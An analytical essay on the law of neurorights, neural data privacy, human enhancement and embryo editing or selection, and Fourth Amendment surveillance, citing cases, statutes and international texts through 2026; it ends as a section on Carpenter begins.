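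Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, objected in 2022 that the neurorights campaign encourages rights inflation. He also accused it of "neuroexceptionalism", treating information about the brain as different in kind from other intimate information, and of "neuroessentialism", roughly the idea that a person is nothing more than a brain. Although Ienca had proposed four new rights, he told Spichak that he is agnostic about whether to reinterpret existing rights or add new ones.

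### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect their physical and psychic integrity. The amendment also requires the law to especially protect brain activity and "the information derived from it". Guido Girardi, a physician and senator, was among its sponsors.

Girardi, by then out of the Senate, also brought the first case. He had bought an Insight headset from Emotiv, a San Francisco company, and chosen the free licence. Only buyers of a "Pro" licence could access their own recordings. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) reports that the data stayed in the company's cloud even after a user deleted the account, and that the privacy policy let Emotiv share it with third parties for purposes Girardi had not specifically approved.

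In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court unanimously found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's psychic integrity and privacy, and ordered it to delete his data. The court also told the public health institute and the customs authority to ensure that the sale and use of the headset complied with the law. The order gave Girardi a remedy against a foreign company within about two years of the amendment.

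The ruling did much less for people who object to what a company infers from the recordings. Emotiv's headset turns raw EEG into performance scores and interprets facial expressions. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that the court dealt clearly with stored recordings but not with later scores or profiles. The health institute did not fill this gap, because it concluded in 2024 that the headset was sold for research and personal use, so it was not a medical device and fell outside the institute's ordinary powers.

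A bill to implement the amendment has passed the Senate, but in April 2026 a committee of the Chamber of Deputies was still hearing experts on it, including Yuste. Four and a half years after the amendment, the special protection it promised still depended mainly on people going to court.

Several Chilean lawyers think the amendment was unnecessary. Danielle Zaror, a law professor at the University of Chile, and Pablo Contreras, of the Central University of Chile, argue that it was irrelevant to the Emotiv case because existing data protection law was enough to get the data deleted. Zaror told Spichak that the campaign rests on a "science fiction fantasy idea" and on a colonial assumption that Chile had no legal protection for brain data. J. Carlos Lara, who directs the Chilean digital rights group Derechos Digitales, worries that neurorights distract from other fundamental rights. He also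 says some prominent supporters greatly exaggerate what the technology can do.

Yuste replies that some of the criticism is "poorly informed", and that neither existing rights nor data privacy law adequately covers neurorights. His foundation analysed seven human rights treaties and found that they did not sufficiently protect brain data. He also suggested that some critics may have industry funding. The experts Spichak interviewed said they had received no funding from neurotechnology companies, and such funding would not show that their argument was wrong.

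The critics have the better argument about Girardi. Chile's constitution already protected psychic integrity and private life, and it has protected personal data since 2018, so a judge who read those rights broadly could have ordered the deletion without the amendment. The amendment might matter more to someone who objects to a score computed from their brain data, because it gives information "derived" from brain activity its own constitutional status. That person may have to sue or wait for the bill to pass.

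Yuste's concern about companies is easier to support than his concern about gaps in the treaties. The Neurorights Foundation examined 30 user agreements for consumer neurotechnology and found that 29 gave the company rights that would let it sell the user's data. But one-sided contracts are a familiar problem in consumer and data protection law, so a legislature can ban these terms without deciding whether mental privacy is a new human right.

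### American neural data laws

The United States has relied on statutes, mostly state ones. It has no comprehensive federal privacy law, as Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but only case by case.

Colorado passed the first neural data law in April 2024. California followed that September, and Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) counted four states by February 2026. All of them added neural data to an existing statute, and the details differ more than the label suggests:

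- **Colorado** protects information from measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, but only as a kind of "biological data", which a company must use or intend to use to identify someone.
- **California** also covers both parts of the nervous system. It excludes anything that a company infers from non-neural information.
- **Connecticut** covers only the central nervous system, meaning the brain and spinal cord. Most of its law took effect in July 2026.
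- **Montana** put neural data into its genetic privacy act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* points out that the act's definition of the companies it regulates still refers to genetic testing and genetic data, so a headset maker that handles no genetic data may escape it, perhaps by accident.

Colorado and Connecticut require companies to get a person's consent before processing sensitive data. California mostly lets consumers tell a company to limit its use of that data, which helps only those who know they can ask.

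New bills have not made the states' definitions of neural data more consistent. Some proposals surveyed in Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* include information derived from behaviour, and others exclude it. Consumer contracts rarely use the term "neural data", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026).

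In September 2025 Senator Chuck Schumer introduced the MIND Act, which would mainly direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and related data, such as heart rate and eye movements, and recommend rules. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for states to adopt, has a committee studying mental privacy, led by Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University.

### Three international texts

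UNESCO's member states adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Its definition is broader than those in the four state laws, covering neural data as well as "indirect" and non-neural data that someone can use to infer mental states, such as eye movements, heart rate variability and skin conductance.

An official guide from UNESCO's national commissions says states should ensure that neurotechnology at work is strictly voluntary, that employees opt in individually and can opt out at any time, and that employers consult workers and their representatives first. It also says employers should not collect the data outside working hours. These terms would give legal force to a worker's freedom to refuse a headset, though she might still reasonably fear that refusing would hurt her chances of promotion.

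Inside Privacy reports that, for consumer products, the Recommendation asks states to prohibit using neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes and using neurotechnology for marketing during sleep. States can write either ban into law without first defining free will.

In a report to the UN General Assembly dated 27 August 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres recommends that states prohibit compulsory or coercive neurotechnology in the justice system, including brain-based lie detection and systems that claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories. He also recommends that courts exclude neural data that officials obtained in violation of freedom of thought, and that all neural data receive the highest level of legal protection. The recommendations do not bind governments.

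Police in India have used a test called Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling since the 2000s, as Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) describes. A suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime, while software looks for signs that the suspect experienced the events. In 2010 India's Supreme Court held that forcing a similar brain-wave test on someone breached the existing right against self-incrimination, which gave the kind of protection that campaigners want from a new right.

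India still permits such tests with consent, and some suspects request one, hoping to clear their names. Once some suspects volunteer, refusing can look like an admission, even though a suspect may only distrust the software. In response, Guterres demands free, informed and revocable consent, access to an independent lawyer, and the highest evidentiary standards for any claim that a suspect agreed. He also wants independent scientists to validate the technology before a court admits the results. A simpler rule would keep all results out of court until then, even with consent, because consent does not make a test accurate.

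Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) reports that he also warns that governments could obtain data from gaming or wellness headsets, or introduce it in court. Someone who bought a headband to sleep better has not consented to the use of their data in an investigation.

In October 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a paper on neural data that included a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. According to LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, the firms generally treated "inferred data", such as a model's conclusions about someone's emotions, as a separate category from physiological recordings. Lawmakers could usefully do the same. The firms reported dealing with medical device regulators, but almost none reported any contact with data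 protection authorities. The sample is small, but the Emotiv headset shows the risk of dealing mainly with medical regulators, since a consumer product can fall outside the medical rules its makers are used to.

### The same mood from three sources

Suppose a woman has been in a low mood for two weeks. She meditates with an EEG headset, wears a watch that records her heart rate and sleep, and writes to friends through a messaging service that analyses what its users type. Each of the three companies independently concludes that her mood is low and sells that conclusion to a life insurer. The harm to her is about the same each time, but the protection for neural data is not:

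| Law or standard | Headset | Watch | Chat log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Only if the company uses the data to identify her or intends to | Doubtful, with the same condition | No |
| California | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Connecticut | Yes | No | No |
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes, on its wording |

It is unclear whether California's definition covers the watch, because the peripheral nervous system helps control the heart but the sensor measures the pulse, not the nerves. Deeth Williams Wall's *Beyond Classification* gives heart-rate variability as an example of information that such definitions may miss. In Chile, a lawyer could argue that a heart rate is information derived from brain activity, but the same argument would cover everything the wearer types.

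The gaps are smaller in practice than they appear in the table. State privacy laws usually treat health information as sensitive too, so a company that labels her "depressed" may need her consent whatever device it used. The company may not need consent to label her "unlikely to renew", even if it relied on the same signs.

The privacy scholar Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient. He criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral nervous system, but he thinks even a good definition would fail to protect the mind, because AI can learn so much about mental activity from other data. Solove's companion essay, *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), cites studies that used Facebook likes to infer people's political party with 85% accuracy and their race with 95%. These figures measure how often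 a model, given one person from each of two groups, can tell which is which, so guessing would score 50%. The studies also inferred beliefs and demographic traits rather than moods. He also cites work that inferred mental illness from social media posts, which is much closer to the woman's case.

The example supports Solove. Requiring the headset company to get her consent does little for her if the messaging company can reach the same conclusion without it. A strict rule for neural data alone may even push insurers towards the cheaper messaging data.

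By contrast, *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* favours special rules for neural information, modelled on those for genetic information, without a new human right. It calls this position neuro-exceptionalism, adopting a label that Bublitz uses as a criticism. One reason for special rules is that people can choose their words but have little control over their brain signals. Another is that companies can store raw recordings now and decode them later with better software. The first reason applies equally to heart rates. The second is stronger, and it supports strict limits on how long companies keep raw recordings, including those that nobody can yet interpret.

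### Regulating uses instead of sources

José Muñoz, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, proposes in The Transmitter regulating neural data by its use rather than its source. He is partly concerned about neuroscientists, who collect and share recordings under definitions that vary by state. A rule based on use could allow a university's sleep study and stop an insurer from pricing policies by mood. It would also treat the woman's three companies alike.

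It fits the Emotiv case quite well. Girardi put the headset on himself, and the recording alone did him no obvious harm. He objected that the company kept the data, locked him out of it and reserved the right to pass it on.

The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly says that regulators should protect people from inferences about their mental and health states. Farahany's position is in between. She would give extra protection to any biometric data that a company uses to infer a mental state, and would keep that data on the device that collected it. This would cover data from the headset and the watch but not the chat log.

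The European Union's AI Act regulates a use of AI by banning systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. However, the European Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data. An employer therefore may not use a headset to detect a bad mood, but may be able to detect one with software that reads the text of staff emails. Drafters who want to regulate a use have to avoid definitions that limit the rule to particular sources of data.

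Rules about uses have two weaknesses that rules about sources lack. First, uses are hard to see. The woman knows she owns a headset, but she will probably never learn why her premium rose, so the rule needs a regulator who can inspect the insurer's models. Second, stored data can end up with people the rule doesn't bind, such as thieves, a company that buys the firm, or the police officers in Guterres's warning.

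It makes sense to combine the two. A legislature could forbid insurers and employers to act on inferred moods, whatever data the inference came from, and also require headset companies to keep raw recordings on the device or delete them quickly. The second rule would apply only to neurotechnology firms, so it could be strict without burdening everyone who handles text.

### Changing a mind without reading it

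Neither kind of rule covers everything that worried Yuste about the mice. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, warned in September 2026 that privacy rules are too narrow for systems that interpret brain activity, respond to it and adapt to the result. In its statement in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group also cautioned that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed.

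An earbud could detect light sleep and play sounds to deepen it, as its owner wants, without the data ever leaving the device. The manufacturer could then adjust the sounds so that she wakes up slightly more anxious, because anxious customers renew their subscriptions. A law about neural data may do little to prevent this, since no one has disclosed or sold her data. This manipulation is a better example of why freedom of thought matters than a leaked recording would be.

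The argument for a new right is strongest for technology that alters the mind. Privacy and data protection already cover most complaints about reading the mind, and a statute can usually fill any gaps. Shaheed's reading of freedom of thought would help against a government that alters minds, but it is unclear how much a state must do about a company that does so, and psychological continuity has no close equivalent in the treaties.

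Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, told Spichak that she does not understand why people ask for new rights before testing the limits of existing ones in court. That test may be slow to come for technology that alters the mind, because the people affected may not know it has happened. Girardi could read in Emotiv's terms what the company was allowed to do, but the woman with the earbud would know only that she had been sleeping badly.

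## Enhanced humans and equal rights

The woman with the earbud never agreed to have her sleep altered, and the change made her life worse. But many people would agree to changes that improved their memory or concentration, and some would buy them for their children. If the technology works well enough, a minority could become far more capable than everyone else. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives all human beings equal dignity and rights from birth, but when it was adopted in 1948, people differed in ability much less than they might in the future.

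Enhancement is the use of technology to raise a capacity beyond what health requires. An implant that gives a deaf woman ordinary hearing is treatment, while one that lets her hear a whisper across the street is enhancement. Many cases are less clear. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* discusses people whose low cognitive ability results from many genes rather than a particular disease. A drug that raised their ability to the average would be hard to classify.

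### Whether rights depend on ability

The argument that equal rights might not survive enhancement runs as follows:

1. Adults may run their own lives because they have enough mental ability to do so. Governments restrict the choices of children, and of some adults with intellectual disabilities, because they think these people do not.
2. Enhancement could put some people as far above ordinary adults as ordinary adults are above the people whose choices governments now restrict.
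3. So the enhanced would be justified in restricting the choices of ordinary adults.

The philosopher Daniel Wikler makes this argument in a book chapter that Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence* quotes at length. He first observes that incompetence depends partly on a person's surroundings. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on a farm but struggle in a city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit itself. Humane governments respond by limiting that person's choices to protect them from serious harm.

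Wikler imagines a society in which enhanced people design mortgages, pensions and ballots that might be too complicated for a present-day accountant to follow. He asks whether the enhanced would be within their rights to take rights away from everyone else, for those people's own good, and answers, "In a word: yes." The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog, calls this a great test case for paternalists, since they would have to accept the same treatment from people with much better minds.

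The first premise is weaker than it looks. Under article 12 of the 2006 disability convention, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them the support they need to use it. The committee that monitors the treaty concluded in 2014 that states should replace guardianship with support. On that view, the enhanced would have to provide the accountant with a good adviser, and would have no right to make the accountant's decisions. Australia and Canada, among others, hold that the convention allows substitute decision-makers in some cases, so Wikler's comparison still has some force.

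*Protecting Civil Liberties in a Cognitively Enhanced Future* answers Wikler from the perspective of classical liberalism, which gives priority to individual liberty. It accepts that competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but defends the liberties of the cognitively normal against an enhanced majority. One way to support this position is to treat competence as a fixed minimum, such as being able to understand a decision and weigh its consequences. The accountant still meets that minimum because their abilities have not changed.

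Wikler can reply that understanding a mortgage means understanding the mortgages people actually use, which the accountant no longer does. The liberal argument therefore also needs the claim that the majority may not make ordinary life so complicated that other people lose their independence. Disability law already imposes a limited duty of this kind by requiring states to make buildings, transport and information accessible. An enhanced society might likewise have to offer a simple mortgage and a ballot that ordinary voters can understand.

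### Buchanan's threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan considers a more basic kind of equality, equality of moral status. Moral status concerns how much a being's interests count and what others may not do to it. For example, most people think humans have a higher moral status than mice, so researchers may do things to mice that they may not do to people.

Buchanan argues that a being only has to reach a threshold of capacity to have equal moral status. Roughly, any being that can act for reasons and hold itself and others accountable is a person, and all persons have the same moral status however well they reason. A brilliant physicist has no stronger right not to be killed than a slow student. Enhancement would raise some people further above the threshold without pushing anyone else below it.

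Buchanan's threshold does not refute Wikler, because people with equal moral status can have different liberties. A ten-year-old has the same right not to be killed as an adult but cannot vote or take out a loan. Enhanced people could accept Buchanan's view and still appoint guardians for everyone else.

If equal status depends on being able to act for reasons, it is also hard to explain why newborn babies and people with very severe cognitive disabilities have it, since they may fall below that threshold. Human rights law avoids the problem by giving rights to every member of the human family without testing anyone's abilities. This is safer for babies, and for ordinary people in an enhanced society, but it leaves open what would happen if some of our descendants were so different that people disputed whether they were human.

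A third difficulty is that there might be a second threshold. If a new capacity separates persons from mice, another might separate post-persons from persons. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks such beings are possible. According to *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, he defines a higher status as a stronger entitlement to some kinds of good treatment and less eligibility for some kinds of harm. In an emergency, a hospital with one dose of a medicine might have to give it to the post-person. Post-persons might even claim a right to use ordinary people in medical research.

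It is hard for Agar to say what the new capacity would be, because reasoning faster or remembering more is only more of what people already have. He can answer that a mouse could not describe reasoning either. But that shows only that a second threshold is conceivable, and people should not give up equal rights because of a capacity no one can describe.

Buchanan's threshold is therefore a fairly good argument against giving enhanced people higher status, but a poor one against making them guardians of unenhanced people. People could also ignore the threshold. European empires used imaginary differences in intelligence to justify denying rights to millions of people, and real differences would be a more convincing excuse.

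### The case for limits

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that rights rest on human nature. He gave the name "Factor X" to what remains after setting aside skin colour, looks, talent and other accidental differences. He thought this entitles everyone to equal respect, and that it is a complex whole that cannot be reduced to reason or any other single trait. Someone who redesigns human nature might therefore damage it without knowing. For this reason he wanted regulators to allow treatment and restrict enhancement. Reason's *The Battle for Your Brain* quotes his call to "use the power of the state" to do so.

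If Factor X survives all the existing differences between people, it is unclear why a better memory would destroy it. Fukuyama could reply that nobody knows which changes are safe. That is a reason for caution about large changes to emotion or character, but a weak reason to forbid modest improvements. His other worry, which *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* also notes, is an "arms race" in which people enhance themselves to keep up with one another. This worry does not depend on Factor X.

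In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the American health lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) drafted a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. It would require states to ban starting a pregnancy by cloning or with an embryo that has an intentional inheritable change. States could not opt out of particular articles. The lawyers also wanted both acts to become international crimes.

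They argued that such experiments would be dangerous for the children. They also argued that no scientist or company has the right to make a decision that affects the whole species, so a body that represents everyone should make it. They added that a legal ban puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. Their most distinctive argument is that successful enhancement would produce a new species or subspecies. The new humans might regard the old ones as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and the old ones might attack first out of fear.

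The argument about democracy is stronger than the prediction of genocide, which depends on a long chain of events. Editing a few genes would not create a separate species, and people with very different abilities already live together, although often badly. A treaty based on the prediction could encourage the hostility it is meant to prevent, by leading people to see edited children as a threat. The argument about safety is strong today, but it would weaken if the technology became safe.

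Opponents also say that a treaty would fail. A defence of enhancement in The New Atlantis (2011) argued that it will happen whatever people think of it. Annas and colleagues mention a similar objection from the biophysicist Gregory Stock, that every country would have an economic incentive to defect and capture the market. The attempt to ban human cloning supports this view. France and Germany proposed a treaty, but in November 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to suspend the talks (Center for Genetics and Society, *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*, 2003). Few governments wanted cloned babies, but they disagreed over whether to ban cloning embryos for research too, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration.

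### A right to modify oneself

Transhumanists, who want people to be free to exceed human limits, claim the opposite right. In a 2001 essay, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg argued for morphological freedom, a person's right to modify their own body. He derives it from rights that most people accept, since in his view the rights to life and to pursue happiness are of little use without control over one's own body, which includes being free to change it. Advocates of cognitive liberty make a similar claim about the mind.

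Sandberg's right is a freedom from interference, so nobody has to pay for another person's modifications. It also protects people who refuse them. A deaf man who does not want an implant could rely on it against a government that thinks he ought to hear. This protection is the most persuasive part of Sandberg's case, because a society that can improve people may become less patient with those who decline.

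In December 2015 Zoltan Istvan, an American running for president as a transhumanist, took a Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the US Capitol. Its six articles include morphological freedom so long as it hurts nobody else, but they go well beyond Sandberg's essay. They extend rights to cyborgs and sentient artificial intelligences, include a right to achieve an indefinite lifespan, and call on governments to fund space travel. Nobody can say who has the duty to provide an indefinite lifespan, or when they would have breached it. Morphological freedom is much clearer, since a court could tell whether a law stops an adult from having an operation.

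Morphological freedom does not justify editing an embryo, because the parents are modifying someone else, who cannot consent and whose own children may inherit the change. Parents would have to appeal to reproductive freedom instead, which gives them much choice but does not cover everything they might do to a child.

Even among adults, one person's freedom can put pressure on another. If half the surgeons in a hospital use brain stimulation to stay alert on long shifts, the others may feel they have to. UNESCO's 2025 Recommendation asks states to protect people from pressure to use neurotechnology for enhancement. A hospital that followed it would not make stimulation a condition of a job. But a ban on explicit pressure would do little if the hospital required nothing and simply promoted whoever did the most operations. The Recommendation covers only the brain and nervous system, so it offers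 even less help against genetic competition between parents.

### The law on inherited changes

UNESCO adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights in 1997, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it in 1998. It describes the human genome as "in a symbolic sense" the heritage of humanity and bans discrimination based on genetic characteristics, which also protects edited children. It rejects reproductive cloning outright, but mentions changes to the germline (eggs, sperm and embryos) only as something that UNESCO's bioethics committee might find contrary to human dignity. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), which opposes the practice, treats the General Assembly's endorsement as a call for restraint, a more definite position than the declaration's text takes.

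Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty of the same year, is binding and much stricter. It allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. Doctors may therefore edit an adult's blood cells to treat sickle cell disease, but they may not edit the same gene in an embryo, even for a medical purpose. They also may not edit an adult's muscles to make her a better sprinter, even though her children would not inherit the change. By 2020, 29 countries had ratified the convention. The United Kingdom, Germany and the United States have not.

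*Heritable human genome editing* describes the traditional view that international human rights law protects the integrity of the human genome itself. This is a doubtful basis for banning heritable editing, because every child is born with some new mutations and a genome has no interests to protect. A ban is easier to defend as protection for future children, who would bear the risk of mistakes and could pass them on to their own children. On that basis, lawmakers would have to reconsider the ban if editing became safer than the disease it was meant to prevent.

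In 2015 the US Congress added a provision to the federal spending bill that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering clinical trials of embryos with heritable modifications, as *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (Darnovsky, 2019) explains. These trials cannot lawfully go ahead without the agency's review.

### Embryo editing in 2026

The Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, twin girls, in 2018. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV. A court later revealed a third gene-edited child, and he spent three years in prison.

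He used CRISPR, which cuts both strands of the DNA and leaves the cell to repair the break. Human embryos are bad at that repair. Base editing is gentler because it nicks one strand and changes a single genetic letter. In September 2026, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University published results from base editing in single-cell human embryos, which the team grew for six or seven days and never implanted. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), in some experiments the change reached every cell of the embryo and development looked normal.

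In other embryos, the editor made changes elsewhere in the genome, and different cells of the same embryo ended up with different DNA. Large pieces of chromosome also went missing, though less often than with CRISPR. An earlier version of the study, which Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* covered in June, had found no large deletions. Embryos often stopped developing when the team delivered the editor as RNA. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) notes that delivery as a protein was compatible with normal development. Egli concludes that it is "currently not possible" to edit embryos safely for patients.

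Companies are going ahead with research anyway. Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, reports that Preventive, based in San Francisco, has raised $30 million. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A New York competitor, Origin Genomics, says it will work only on severe inherited diseases, and Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, describes it testing its technology on cells. Origin's founder, Cathy Tie, hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws to get round the federal prohibitions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. The same campaign group counted bans in more than 70 countries in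 July and also cited a call by gene therapy societies for a moratorium (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026).

### Embryo selection in 2026

Embryo selection does not change DNA, so Article 13 does not cover it. A couple creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a company reads the DNA of a few cells from each. The company adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, which estimates the chance of a disease or the likely level of a trait. The parents then choose an embryo to implant.

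Companies already sell embryo screening. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) puts the price at up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. Orchid charges less, about $12,500 for five embryos, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Herasight predicts height and IQ as well as disease, and Nucleus Genomics adds eye colour and left-handedness. By May 2026 the companies had helped create dozens, possibly hundreds, of screened babies.

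The estimated benefits of embryo selection are small. Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?* cites a 2019 study which found that choosing the best of ten embryos by genetic score would add about 2.9 centimetres of height or three IQ points, and much less with fewer than five embryos. Three points would move an average child from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the gains are limited partly because siblings vary genetically only half as much as the whole population does. Genetic scores have improved since 2019, so the gain is probably larger now, but nobody has followed children chosen this way into adulthood.

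Mild intellectual disability begins at an IQ of around 70, or 30 points below the average. The gap in Wikler's thought experiment is about ten times the gain that the 2019 study found. Selection over several generations, or safe editing of many genes at once, might eventually produce a gap that large, but nothing sold today comes close.

How much embryo selection lowers disease risk depends heavily on the family. Herasight claims that when both parents have type 2 diabetes, testing ten embryos can cut the child's risk by 12 to 20 percentage points, from a baseline of 40 to 60%. *PEStimate*, a public tool for predicting such benefits, shows that earlier models overestimated them by assuming that the chosen embryo would always lead to a birth. For breast cancer, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* found that differences between embryos were usually modest, and advised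 against routine screening. Selecting for one trait can also affect another. A 2022 study linked genes for higher IQ to a greater risk of Parkinson's disease.

The law varies more for embryo selection than for editing. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) compares ten countries with large IVF industries. The United States allows polygenic selection, the United Kingdom has declared it unlawful, and seven others, including China, Japan and France, probably do not permit it. Russia may allow it for disease. Wealthy parents can travel to avoid these rules, so a national ban mostly restricts people who cannot afford the trip.

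### Benefits that depend on outranking others

Live Science (2026) points out that most Americans cannot afford polygenic selection, and that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, does not cover IVF. Whether this is unjust and what a government should do about it depend on the kind of benefit parents are buying.

Suppose a hundred students compete for ten places at a medical school that admits those with the highest exam marks. Ten families buy their children an enhancement that raises marks. Three of these children, who would otherwise have just missed out, get in and displace three other students. If the government then pays to enhance all hundred students, at $50,000 each, every student gets the same increase in marks. The programme costs $5 million, and the same ten students get in as would have if no one had been enhanced.

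If the ten families had instead bought protection from diabetes, nobody else's child would be more likely to get the disease. If all hundred families had it, all hundred children would be safer. A simple way to tell the two kinds of benefit apart is to ask whether a person would still want a benefit if everyone else had it too.

| Benefit | If only some people have it | If everyone has it | Fair access |
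|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of diabetes | Others lose nothing | Everyone gains | Extend it, starting with those at highest risk |
| Resistance to infection | Others gain too, because fewer people can infect them | Everyone gains more | Pay for it publicly, as with vaccines |
| Greater height | Shorter people fall behind | Almost nobody gains | Do not subsidise it |
| Better memory | Others lose places, but patients may get better doctors | The ranking stays the same and care may improve | Subsidise it only if the second effect is large |

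Unequal access to health benefits is a reason to widen access. Banning the treatment until everyone can have it would leave some children with diabetes and help nobody. People can also claim access under the right to health, and perhaps under the right to share in scientific progress. However, a government does not have to fund the treatment at any price. If Herasight's estimate is right, embryo screening for 100 couples in which both partners have diabetes would prevent 12 to 20 cases. At $50,000 a couple, each case prevented would cost $250,000 to about $417,000, before the cost of IVF. A health service could probably prevent more diabetes by spending the money on diet, exercise and drugs.

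When the benefit of an enhancement comes from outranking others, giving everyone equal access to it is expensive and achieves little. It is better to change the competition, for instance by training more doctors or choosing by lottery among all qualified applicants. These measures also help students who lose out to rivals with private tutors, and they do not require anyone to inspect a student's genome.

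Enhancements to memory and intelligence are the difficult cases because they give a child an advantage over others and also benefit the public. Parents may pay for one to help their child get into medical school, and the public then gets a better doctor. A government could fund such an enhancement if it were safe and the public gain were large, but it should first make sure that students without it can still become doctors. Otherwise parents who would rather refuse will feel that they have no choice.

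## Mass surveillance and the limits of privacy law

Almost everyone with a phone leaves records of where they go, whom they talk to and what they read. American constitutional law protects only some of those records. These gaps matter more now that AI can do much of the surveillance work that once took many officers.

### The Fourth Amendment and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment, part of the US Bill of Rights, forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. It allows a judge to issue a warrant only on probable cause, which roughly means good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Officers need neither a warrant nor a reason for actions that don't count as a "search" or a "seizure", and much of surveillance law is therefore about what counts as a search.

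In 1928 the Supreme Court held that tapping a phone line from outside a house was not a search, because no officer had entered it. The Court abandoned that view in *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case in which FBI agents had recorded a man's calls by attaching a device to the outside of a public phone booth. Since then, courts have mainly asked whether the person expected privacy and whether society considers that expectation reasonable.

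The Court then limited the new test. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) it held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records of the account. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it held the same about the numbers a robbery suspect had dialled. The Court reasoned that anyone who gives information to a company risks the company passing it on. Under this third-party doctrine, information handed to a company generally loses Fourth Amendment protection.

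In 1979 the third-party doctrine mostly let the government obtain cheques and phone numbers without a warrant. Companies now also hold records of people's movements, purchases and searches. Courts have treated the contents of messages differently. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the government needs a warrant to make an email provider hand over a customer's emails.

### The price of following someone

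In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and used it to follow a car to a cabin. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads, but it left open whether the same rule would apply to round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen. Police still had to drive within range of the beeper, so they could not track many people at once this way.

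In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents tracked a suspected drug dealer's car by GPS for 28 days. All nine justices agreed this was a search. The majority relied on the agents having physically attached the tracker to his car, reasoning that does not protect someone tracked through their own phone. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, thought the length of the tracking mattered more. He argued that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Following a person for weeks cost so much that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was doing it to them.

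On Alito's reasoning, what people can reasonably expect depends partly on what the police can afford. The lawyer Kevin Bankston and the technologist Ashkan Soltani estimated the costs in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014):

| Method of following one person | Approximate cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Covert team in five cars | $275 |
| GPS tracker on a car, over 28 days | $0.36 |
| Location data from the phone company, over 28 days | As little as $0.04 |

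Following someone for 28 days would cost $184,800 with five cars and about $240 with a GPS tracker. Bankston and Soltani suggested a rule of thumb that a technique probably violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the one it replaces, or less. The beeper in *Knotts* cost about 40 percent as much as the cars, so the rule fits the rulings in both *Knotts* and *Jones*.

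The rule works less well as a general test. A fingerprint database is far cheaper than the detective work it replaces, but it reveals little about a person's life. A technique that gets cheaper in several small steps might also never trigger the rule. A large fall in cost is better treated as a warning that an old protection may have disappeared. Courts that rely on people's expectations have a further problem, because expectations change. Once everyone knows tracking is cheap and common, a government can argue that nobody reasonably expects to avoid it.

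### *Carpenter* and the data brokers

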